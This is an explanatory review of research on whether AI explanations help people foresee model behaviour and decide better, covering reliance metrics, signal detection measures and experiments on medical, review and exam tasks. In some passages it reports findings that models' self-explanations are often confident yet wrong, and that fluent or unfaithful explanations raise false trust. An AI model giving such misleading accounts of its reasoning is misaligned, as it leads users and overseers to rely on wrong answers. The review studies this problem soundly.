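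After people received the explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%, and their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The accuracy gain is about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which may well be luck. People were also considering the questions for a second time, which could account for some of the change in both figures. Still, the explanations seem to have made people much more confident without improving their accuracy much.

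Participants' comments suggest that they predicted the model's answers well when the explanation stated a rule that applied to the new question. The Oscars explanation cites differences in both shape and purpose, so readers can't tell from it how the model would answer if the shapes were the same. Other explanations misled people. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

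Two language models made the same kind of predictions and appeared to gain far more from the explanations than people did. Averaged over all conditions, accuracy rose by about 30 points for the weaker model, GPT-3.5, and about 15 points for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. But the models could decline to guess, which counted as an error, while people had to answer. In one condition, GPT-3.5 guessed on 44.2% of the questions without explanations and 77.2% with them. Its overall accuracy rose from 35.8% to 65.9%, but the share of its guesses that were right rose only from 80.8% to 85.4%. Scoring every refusal as a coin flip shrinks the 30-point gain in this condition to about 14 points.

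### Written reasons compared with highlighted evidence

In a later paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth compared self-explanations with feature attributions put into words. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The attribution method altered parts of the passage and measured the effect on the answer. A template then turned the result into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of answers GPT-5 mini predicted exactly.

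| Explanation | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Reason written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Most influential evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Reasons written after the answer, which are what users get when they ask a chatbot to justify itself, helped much less than a plain template containing one sentence from the passage. Rewording the evidence in smoother prose also removed most of its benefit.

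The large gain from reasoning traces doesn't necessarily mean that predictors understand the model better. In one of the paper's examples, the follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the trace includes a statement that the passage doesn't mention that office. A predictor that reads this needs little understanding of the model to predict that it won't give a date.

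Hong and Roth also used traces from one model to predict the answers of another. Traces from Llama 3 added 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama 3 and an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage or the question that helped predict any of the models. The experiment with the short profiles showed the same pattern.

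### No gain on unexpected behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues used a harder test. They collected responses to tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and had a language model look for unexpected behaviour. Another model then edited the prompts to find the cause.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 to explain a program containing a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, its explanation gave the function's range for the inputs 10 and 2 as 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses. Gemma 3 seems to have based the range on the names rather than the arithmetic.

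For two other models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether self-explanations help anyone foresee such results. Five predictors of differing ability read a conversation and judged whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing it if the behaviour became at least 50 percentage points more or less common, and as not changing it if the difference was at most 15 points. With explanations from the ordinary versions of the two models, the predictors did no better than with the conversation alone. (The researchers also tested tools that read a model's internal activity, and those didn't help either.)

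The researchers then trained the two models on tens of thousands of reports from such investigations, so that they would name specific causes and the edits that would reveal them. The new explanations made confident, detailed claims that were often wrong. They helped the weakest predictors, which could infer little from the conversation on their own. But they hurt the strongest, which often predicted correctly from the conversation and then changed their answers because of the explanation. Testing only a weak predictor would have made the training look successful.

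### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What the model did | What changed | Effect of its own explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Judged short profiles and moral dilemmas | Usually one or two details | Removed 11% to 37% of errors by model predictors |
| Hong and Roth | Answered general-knowledge questions | The wording or conditions of the question | Raised people's accuracy by 2 points |
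| *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* | Answered questions about a passage | The question, but not the passage | Raised a model predictor's accuracy by 3 to 24 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Behaved unexpectedly in long conversations | An edit to the prompt | None before training, mixed after it |

An explanation is more likely to mention what a researcher changes when the input has few details. A patient profile has about ten, and the altered case changes one or two of them, so an explanation that names the three most important will often mention one that changed. A conversation with a chatbot has hundreds of words, and the cause of a mistake may be the name of a variable, so an explanation can describe several real influences and still miss the one that the researcher edits.

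The way the researchers selected the behaviour probably matters even more. The experiment with profiles tested explanations where they are most likely to succeed, because the profiles call for ordinary judgements, for which the textbook reason is often the real one. The experiment with real conversations used cases where the model behaved unexpectedly. Explanations are most likely to fail there, since a sensible-sounding reason is likely to be wrong. For example, Gemma 3 might not have made its mistake if it had detected that the names "max" and "min" were misleading it. How much explanations help with an average request to a chatbot remains unknown.

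The unexpected cases are the important ones for someone who wants to catch errors. Telling a doctor that a model considers chest pain when it diagnoses heart disease is not very useful, because the doctor would have assumed so.

### Can a model stand in for a person?

Researchers often use language models as the predictors because they are fast. Five of them can each make 7,000 predictions about 18 models, which would take people years. It is much less certain whether the results apply to people.

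Of these experiments, only Hong and Roth's directly compares people's predictions with a language model's. On the questions that people had answered, GPT-3.5 made the same yes-or-no prediction as they did 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% of the time with them. Averaging the published figures for GPT-4.1 gives about 57% in both cases. This agreement is barely higher than the 52% expected by chance between two people who are each right 61% of the time and make unrelated mistakes.

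A model can be a useful substitute for people even if its guesses differ from theirs, as long as the same explanations help both. The little evidence on this isn't encouraging. Explanations helped people most, by 6 points, on questions to which the researchers had added background facts. They helped GPT-4.1 least on those questions, by 1 to 2 points, because it already predicted about 80% of the answers without them. The human figure comes from only 100 questions, so the difference could be due to chance.

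In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) offer more hopeful but indirect evidence. They gave reasoning traces from one model to others and measured how often the others then agreed on an answer to a medical calculation. Fifteen researchers in computing or healthcare rated some of the traces, and those that produced more agreement also received better ratings. However, the comparison covered only four sources of traces, and the raters didn't predict what a model would do. Models that shared a trace also agreed on wrong answers more often, so agreement doesn't show that a trace's reasoning is sound.

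The measured benefit of an explanation also depends on which model is used as the predictor. GPT-3.5 appeared to gain twice as much as GPT-4.1 from the same explanations, and the explanations that Karvonen and colleagues obtained by training helped some predictors and harmed others. A normalised gain therefore describes an explanation together with a particular predictor, and nobody has established which predictor most resembles a doctor or a loan officer. People might be like the weak predictors, which have more room to improve, or like the strong ones, whose accuracy can fall further when an explanation is wrong.

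For now, it seems reasonable to use models to compare many explanations and then test the most promising ones on people. The models and the people should predict the same answers, with and without explanations, and neither should be allowed to decline. Researchers can then check whether the explanations that raise the models' accuracy also raise people's. If they do, models can do more of the testing for that task and that kind of user.

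## How does one measure whether an explanation improves a decision?

An explanation can change people's decisions without helping them understand the model, for instance by making them more willing to accept any suggestion from the model. Researchers therefore have to measure the decisions directly.

An invented example shows how the measures differ. A hospital model classifies 100 patients as fit to go home, and 80 of them are. For each patient, a doctor either accepts the classification and discharges the patient, or rejects it and keeps the patient another night. Without explanations, doctors accept 60 of the 80 correct classifications and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 72 of the correct ones and 14 of the wrong ones.

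### Trust and reliance

Many researchers ask users how much they trust a model. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is the attitude that a system will help its user in an uncertain situation. Reliance is what the user observably does, such as accepting or rejecting the advice.

Trust and reliance don't always go together. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who doesn't trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. In an experiment by Sun, people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so their reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

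More reliance isn't necessarily better either. The doctors in the example accept 86 judgements with explanations and 68 without, but these totals don't show whether they accept the right ones. Appropriate reliance means accepting the model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Users can fall short of appropriate reliance in two ways, each with its own rate:

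over-reliance = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

under-reliance = right answers rejected / all right answers

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 8 / 20 = 40% | 14 / 20 = 70% |
| Under-reliance | 20 / 80 = 25% | 8 / 80 = 10% |
| Right decisions out of 100 | 60 + 12 = 72 | 72 + 6 = 78 |

Accuracy rises from 72% to 78%, but the doctors now send home 14 of the 20 patients who should have stayed, up from 8. A study that reported only accuracy would make the explanations look successful. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 16 reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance and only 8 under-reliance.

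The effect on accuracy also depends on how often the model is right. The explanations raise doctors' acceptance of right judgements by 15 percentage points and of wrong ones by 30, so they improve accuracy only if the model is right more than twice as often as it is wrong. If the same doctors were tested on 50 right and 50 wrong judgements, the explanations would lower their accuracy from 67.5% to 60%.

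Researchers often use such balanced sets because a good model makes too few errors to study. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, chose hotel reviews so that their model was right on half of them, although its usual accuracy was 86%. A researcher can apply the over-reliance and under-reliance rates from a balanced set to the real mix of cases if people behave the same way when errors are rarer.

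A person and a model achieve complementary performance if they do better together than either does alone:

accuracy together > the higher of (accuracy of the person alone, accuracy of the model alone)

Discharging everyone, as the model suggests, would be right for 80 patients. The doctors fall 8 points short of that without explanations and 2 points short with them, so neither group achieves complementary performance. Schemmer and colleagues point out that people can pick out the model's correct answers only if its errors have a recognisable pattern. If the errors are random, the best policy is always to follow either the person or the model, whichever is more accurate on average.

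### Why people should answer first

Doctors who accept wrong advice from an AI may have reached the same conclusion alone. Schemmer and colleagues object that the usual rates can't separate these cases from those in which the advice misled someone. They therefore ask people to decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards.

Suppose the doctors in the example also record a decision before they see the model's judgement, and they are right about 65 patients. The next table shows what happens to the 100 decisions if doctors never change their minds when the model agrees with them.

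| Doctor's first decision | Model | Final decision | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 10 | 22 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 12 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 5 |

Schemmer and colleagues use only the four middle rows, where the doctor and the model disagree at first. They calculate two ratios:

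relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to the model's right answer / cases where the person was wrong at first and the model right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers that the person keeps / cases where the person was right at first and the model wrong

Without explanations, RAIR is 10 / 30 = 33% and RSR is 12 / 15 = 80%. These values are realistic, since *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) estimates 34% and 80% across ten datasets. With explanations, the doctors correct more of their own mistakes, which raises RAIR to 22 / 30 = 73%, but they also abandon more of their right answers, which lowers RSR to 6 / 15 = 40%.

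The ratios also show what better explanations would have to achieve. In the example,

right decisions = 50 + 30 × RAIR + 15 × RSR

If the doctors still kept 80% of their right answers and their RAIR were above 60%, they would make more right decisions than the model's 80. If both ratios were 100%, the doctors would be right about 95 patients.

A researcher needs to report both ratios because an explanation can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples led to a higher RAIR than feature attributions but a lower RSR than no explanation.

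Readers also have to check how a paper defines over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis divide harmful switches by all the cases where the person and the model initially disagreed, which gives much lower figures for the same behaviour.

| Definition of over-reliance | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, out of all wrong answers | 8 / 20 = 40% | 14 / 20 = 70% |
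| Right first answers abandoned, out of those the model wrongly contradicted (1 − RSR) | 3 / 15 = 20% | 9 / 15 = 60% |
| Right first answers abandoned, out of all first disagreements | 3 / 45 = 7% | 9 / 45 = 20% |

Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review asked participants for an answer before showing them the model's. But many real users see the model's output straight away, and committing to an answer first may make people slower to give it up. Berger and colleagues show how to estimate switching without a first answer, by comparing people who see the advice with a separate group who never do. If 60% of the unadvised group disagree with the model about a case, but only 40% of the advised group do, then about a third of those who would have disagreed adopted the model's answer. This method estimates the average rate of switching, but it can't identify which individuals switched.

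### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The doctors in the example accept more right judgements and more wrong ones. They may just have become more willing to accept any judgement, or their ability to tell right judgements from wrong ones may also have changed. Signal detection theory separates these two effects.

The theory treats each judgement as more or less convincing to the doctor, who accepts it if it is convincing enough. Right judgements are more convincing on average, but the two kinds overlap. The measure d′ is the distance between their averages, in standard deviations, on the assumption that both kinds follow normal curves of equal width:

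d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If people accept right and wrong answers equally often, d′ is 0.

Without explanations: d′ = z(0.75) − z(0.40) = 0.674 + 0.253 ≈ 0.93

With explanations: d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.70) = 1.282 − 0.524 ≈ 0.76

The doctors have become slightly worse at telling right judgements from wrong ones, and much more willing to accept them overall. Researchers measure this willingness with the response bias, c, which is minus half the sum of the same two z values. Lower values mean greater willingness, and c falls from −0.21 to −0.90. If the doctors had become more willing but kept their original d′ of 0.93, accepting 90% of the right judgements would have meant accepting about 13 of the 20 wrong ones. They actually accepted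 14, so greater willingness accounts for about five of the six additional errors.

Berger and colleagues calculate d′ only from cases where the person and the model disagreed at first. In the example, this gives 0.41 without explanations and 0.37 with them. The values are lower because they leave out the model's judgements that doctors accepted after reaching the same conclusion themselves. By this measure, the explanations barely affected how well doctors resolved disagreements. Berger and colleagues also applied the measure to real experiments with explanations and found no clear overall pattern in d′.

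Two technical problems come up often. The first is that z is infinite if people accept every right answer. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, avoids this by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. The second is that the assumption of normal curves may be wrong. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses A′, which doesn't need that assumption. In the example, A′ falls from 0.76 to 0.72.

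Small studies can't measure d′ precisely enough to compare two groups. A researcher would need roughly 6,000 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in d′ from 0.93 to 0.76, even if every decision were independent. Detecting the rise in over-reliance from 40% to 70% takes only about 40 wrong judgements per group.

A simpler check is whether explanations increase people's acceptance of right advice more than of wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. According to the paper, these results therefore don't establish that the explanations helped people tell the two apart.

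### When some mistakes cost more than others

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but sending home a sick patient is usually worse than keeping a healthy one overnight. Suppose the first mistake does 5 units of harm and the second does 1.

| Who decides | Right decisions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the model's judgement | 65 | 5 × 5 + 30 = 55 |
| Doctors with the model's judgement | 72 | 8 × 5 + 20 = 60 |
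| Doctors with the judgement and an explanation | 78 | 14 × 5 + 8 = 78 |
| Model alone (everyone goes home) | 80 | 20 × 5 = 100 |

Ranking by the harm from mistakes reverses the ranking by accuracy. With explanations, there are 12 fewer unnecessary nights in hospital, but 6 more sick patients are sent home. Explanations therefore improve decisions overall only if sending a sick patient home is less than twice as bad as an unnecessary night in hospital.

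The choice also affects the test for complementary performance. Both groups that saw the model's judgement made more mistakes than the model alone, but their mistakes cost less. The doctors by themselves did better on cost than either group.

### How good could the decisions have been?

When an explanation doesn't help, it may contain nothing useful, or people may fail to use what it contains. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose a way to distinguish these cases. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each situation occurs and always chooses the action with the best expected result. The value of an explanation's information is how much it improves that person's decisions:

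value of the information = best average result using the explanation − best average result using no information about the individual case

With no information about individual patients, the best policy in the example is to treat everyone alike. Discharging everyone gives the most correct decisions (80), while keeping everyone gives the lowest loss (also 80), because only the 80 healthy patients stay unnecessarily.

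Now suppose that some explanations cite the patient's blood tests and others cite only the patient's age. In one version of the hospital, 72 of the 77 patients with blood-test explanations are fit to go home, compared with 8 of the other 23. Discharging only the first group gives 72 + 15 = 87 right decisions. The 5 patients wrongly discharged count 5 points each and the 8 wrongly kept count 1 point each, for a loss of 5 × 5 + 8 = 33. The explanations are therefore informative, since they could lower the loss from 80 to 33. The doctors' actual loss is 78, so they use almost none of this information. Training them to check whether an explanation cites blood tests might help.

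In another version, 80% of the patients are fit to go home whichever kind of explanation they have, so no rule based on the kind of explanation can beat treating everyone alike. If the doctors' results are the same as before, training them to look for the blood tests would be useless, and the hospital needs a different explanation.

An informative explanation may still repeat what doctors already know. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate how much the ideal decision-maker gains from the explanation when it has already seen people's own decisions. If the doctors already keep every patient whose explanation cites only age, showing them that explanation adds nothing. A researcher can estimate this gain from a pilot study in which no one sees an explanation.

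The last step is to measure what people achieve:

behavioural value = people's average result with the explanation − their average result without it

In the example, this is a gain of 6 right decisions per 100 patients, or a loss of 18 when measured by cost. Both groups of doctors are less accurate than someone who always accepts the model's answer, knowing only that it is right 80% of the time. Guo and colleagues see such results as a sign that the task was badly designed, because telling people the model's accuracy might have helped as much as the explanation did.

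They reanalysed two earlier experiments in this way. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, nearly all the explanations added almost no information to their own decisions, so it isn't surprising that the explanations hardly helped. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, heat maps and similar examples did add information, and accuracy rose. But accuracy also rose by 7 percentage points with randomly coloured heat maps, compared with 10 for real ones. Better decisions therefore don't prove that people used the information in an explanation.

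Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from the input and the model's output can't help an ideal decision-maker who already has both. A heat map of an X-ray contains nothing that such a person couldn't work out from the X-ray and the model's output. Explanations can still help real people, who don't extract everything from the X-ray. The most any explanation could help depends on the task, and a researcher can estimate this limit before choosing an explanation. If treating every case alike is already nearly as good as using all the information, no explanation can help much.

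### What the calculation assumes

The researcher has to put a value on each outcome. In a demonstration with chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues gave a biopsy 1 point if the patient had the disease and 0 if not, and gave 0.5 points for doing no biopsy. They chose the 0.5 for illustration, and a different number could change how valuable the information appears. With the hospital's costs, discharging a patient is the better choice only if the chance that the patient is fit exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50%. When people disagree on the values, a researcher can repeat the calculation with a range of them to see whether the conclusion changes.

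The ideal decision-maker also knows in advance that 80% of the patients are fit and how this share differs between the two kinds of explanation. Real doctors know neither unless someone tells them or they learn from experience, so they may decide badly even if they understand each explanation perfectly. Researchers can reduce this problem by stating the model's accuracy and giving participants practice cases with feedback. They also need to use the rates that users will meet in practice, because a balanced test set would give participants the wrong initial expectations.

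Even an ideal decision-maker makes mistakes. Five patients with blood-test explanations are too ill to go home, but nothing in the explanations identifies them. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* that researchers should compare people's decisions with the best decision possible at the time, not with what was learned afterwards. Counting those five patients as doctors' errors would overstate how badly the doctors used the explanations.

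Estimating the best decision is harder when explanations are heat maps or written reasons than when they fall into two categories. Almost every heat map is unique, so a computer can match each one to its outcome and make the explanations look perfectly informative. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar explanations and testing the resulting rule on new cases. But groups that are too broad can hide real information, so a finding that an explanation is uninformative depends on how well the explanations were grouped.

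Doctors may also know things that are missing from the researcher's data, such as how a patient looks or whether anyone is at home to help. The calculated limit would then be too low. To check for this, a researcher can add the doctors' own decisions to the data and see whether the best achievable result improves.

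## Do explanations help people decide better and catch a model's errors?

Several early experiments found that people decide more accurately when an AI system explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in these experiments the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. The table gives four of their examples.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI and its explanations |
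|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews, second study | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Predicting someone's income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Estimating the fat content of food | 46% | 75% | 74% |

In each case, people would have done even better by accepting every answer the AI gave. The explanations may have helped only by leading people to agree with the AI more often, which would make decisions worse if the AI were less accurate than its users.

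### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people. Each person either judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from an American law school admission test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. In pilot tests, people working alone scored 85% to 87% on the reviews and 67% on the logic questions.

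One group worked without the AI. The other groups, of about 100 people each, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and most of them also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted words that influenced the AI's answer. For logic questions, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, each an argument of one or two sentences, because they found no program that could write good ones. People who judged reviews earned a bonus if they scored above 90%, so they couldn't get it by always agreeing with the AI.

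On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, better than people or the AI alone. Those who also saw highlighted words were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations to the confidence score did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. For the beer reviews, this is fairly strong evidence against a benefit, since the spread of people's scores rules out an improvement of more than about one point on those 50 reviews.

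On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, which the averages hide. On the book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those mistakes for themselves and became more sceptical of the AI, since they learned the right answer after each review.

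The confidence score may have left little for explanations to add. In each set of reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews with the lowest confidence scores, so people already knew where to look. Even higher-quality highlights, chosen by a researcher, led to no greater accuracy than highlights chosen by LIME, though people liked them. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the researcher's highlights rated the AI's assistance as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

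*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) found no clear benefit from explanations, even when people saw no confidence score. Three hundred people each made 50 predictions about either whether someone had a high income or whether a defendant would reoffend. A third worked alone, a third saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction and an Anchor rule that explained it. On the income task, where the AI was right about 84% of the time, its predictions made people more accurate, but adding the rules made no significant further difference. On the reoffending task, where the AI was right about 69% of the time, neither the predictions nor the rules had a significant effect. Each group had only 50 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of a few percentage points.

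People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but explanations did not significantly improve their ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Only 14 of the 200 people who saw predictions were more accurate than the AI, and 10 of those 14 had seen no explanation. These numbers are too small to show that explanations did harm.

A later experiment with 274 people, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, compared feature attributions, similar examples and both together. None improved reliance compared with advice without an explanation, although explanations with examples seemed to make the model's predictions easier to interpret.

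### Heat maps that had nothing to do with the prediction

If people use explanations to catch errors, an explanation that makes no sense should make them more cautious. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested this in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* by asking 1,058 people to guess the ages of people in photographs. Most participants saw a model's prediction first, and some also saw a heat map meant to explain it.

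All the predictions came from the same model, but they were shown with three kinds of heat map. The first kind came from that model and mostly highlighted the eyes and the lines on the face. The second came from another model, which the researchers had trained on photographs where the brightness of the background indicated the person's age. These maps often highlighted the background as well as the face. The third kind consisted of random blotches near the edge of the picture.

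| What people saw besides the photograph | Average error in years | How reasonable the heat maps seemed (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | |
| Prediction | 8.4 | |
| Prediction and its real heat map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and a heat map from the second model | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction and a random heat map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The predictions reduced people's errors, but none of the heat maps made a significant further difference. The faulty maps also did not significantly reduce people's trust, which Chu and colleagues measured by how close people's guesses were to the model's predictions. One participant said the model had recognised the face poorly, but went along with its predictions because the ages sounded mostly correct.

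This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Given the confidence interval, the random maps could have moved people's guesses up to 1.48 years further from the predictions, which would be a substantial loss of trust. Ignoring the faulty maps was also harmless here because the predictions came from a good model. With a real system, a heat map that highlights the wall behind someone's head might mean that the model did base its prediction on the wall, and people who ignored the map could miss the error.

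### What 106 experiments show together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and both together. To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score together − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation of the scores

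Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Neither explaining the AI's answers nor showing its confidence made a significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers shift their attention to other factors.

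Whether a person and an AI do better together than either does alone depends partly on which of them is better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). For example, one research team gave people an AI that was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People identified 81% of bird images correctly alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

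The analysis doesn't show that explanations have no effect. It considered only whether an explanation was present, so helpful and harmful explanations could have cancelled each other out. The experiments also differed widely, and about 98% of the variation in how people and AI together compared with the better of the two alone came from something other than chance in sampling participants. Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few studies to test whether an explanation's effect depends on factors such as the type of AI.

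### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the model's answer, and that its faithfulness is largely irrelevant for this purpose.

Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, people can check this only by solving the maze. If the AI draws the path, they just have to see whether it crosses a wall. They then need to solve only the mazes that the AI got wrong, so the person and the AI together can do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person. Fok and Weld compare this to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions may take extremely long to find but are quick to check. However, a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit.

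Most explanations don't allow such a check. If an AI labels a hotel review as fake and highlights the word "luxurious", the reader learns which word may have influenced the label but still can't tell whether the review is fake. In the earlier question-answering example, the two sentences about Ghanzi and the Kalahari do let a reader check the answer, provided they come from a trustworthy text.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the answer.

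| Could people verify the answer from the explanation? | Results | Better together than either alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3 |

In the three exceptions, people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence also outperformed both, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. The pattern is striking, but it rests on only five successes, and Fok and Weld devised the theory to explain results like these. They also decided which explanations allowed verification. A better test would use a single task and vary how hard the answer is to check.

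Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, did this in five experiments with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to find the exits of mazes. They argue that people choose whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. In its simplest form, the idea is that someone will check an answer if

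effort of checking < chance that the AI is wrong × cost of accepting a wrong answer

In a maze task, over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to understand, and how much good performance paid. According to the summary in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easier to understand, and people used them more often when accuracy paid better.

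These results support the theory but don't independently confirm it, because the maze experiments are among the five successes that Fok and Weld counted. Mazes are also unusually easy to check, because a path is either open or blocked. When a model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, nobody can verify the prediction on the spot.

The inequality may help explain some of the earlier disappointing results. Bansal and colleagues paid 5 cents for each right decision, and the AI was wrong on 16% of the reviews. Apart from the bonus for high scores, catching every mistake was therefore worth less than a cent per review on average, so many people may have decided that careful checking wasn't worth the effort.

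### Sources and contradictions in a language model's answers

Language models explain their answers in fluent prose, which can make people too confident in the answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which people overestimated a language model's accuracy when they saw its default explanations. It also cites Sharma and colleagues (2024), whose participants rated answers with unfaithful and genuine explanations equally trustworthy when they saw each kind separately.

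Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations of answers to general-knowledge questions. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Providing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased appropriate reliance on right ones. This fits the theory about checking, because a reader can open a link and compare the source with the answer. Kim and colleagues add that junk sources or broken links would presumably not help.

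Contradictions also led people to rely less on wrong answers. If an explanation gives a river's length as 900 kilometres in one sentence and 1,200 in the next, a reader who knows nothing about the river can see that at least one figure is wrong. Kim and colleagues note that a language model can also give different responses to the same question, so users may notice a contradiction by asking again. Readers get fewer of these warnings from a model that contradicts itself less often, though its explanations can still be wrong.

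### Judging answers to problems too hard to solve

Palod and colleagues tested people who could not easily solve the problems themselves. They gave each participant, all high school graduates, eight difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. They chose the problems so that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random. Participants judged whether each of the model's answers was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

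The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. Everyone saw the problem and R1's answer, together with one of the following:

- no explanation
- R1's full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace by another model
- an argument that the answer was right, which another model wrote afterwards
- arguments for and against the answer, written in the same way

The paper's main measure, false trust, differs from over-reliance because it divides by the answers that people accepted:

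false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

The next table combines results from the paper. The d′ values measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones, and can be calculated from the first two columns.

| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
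| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

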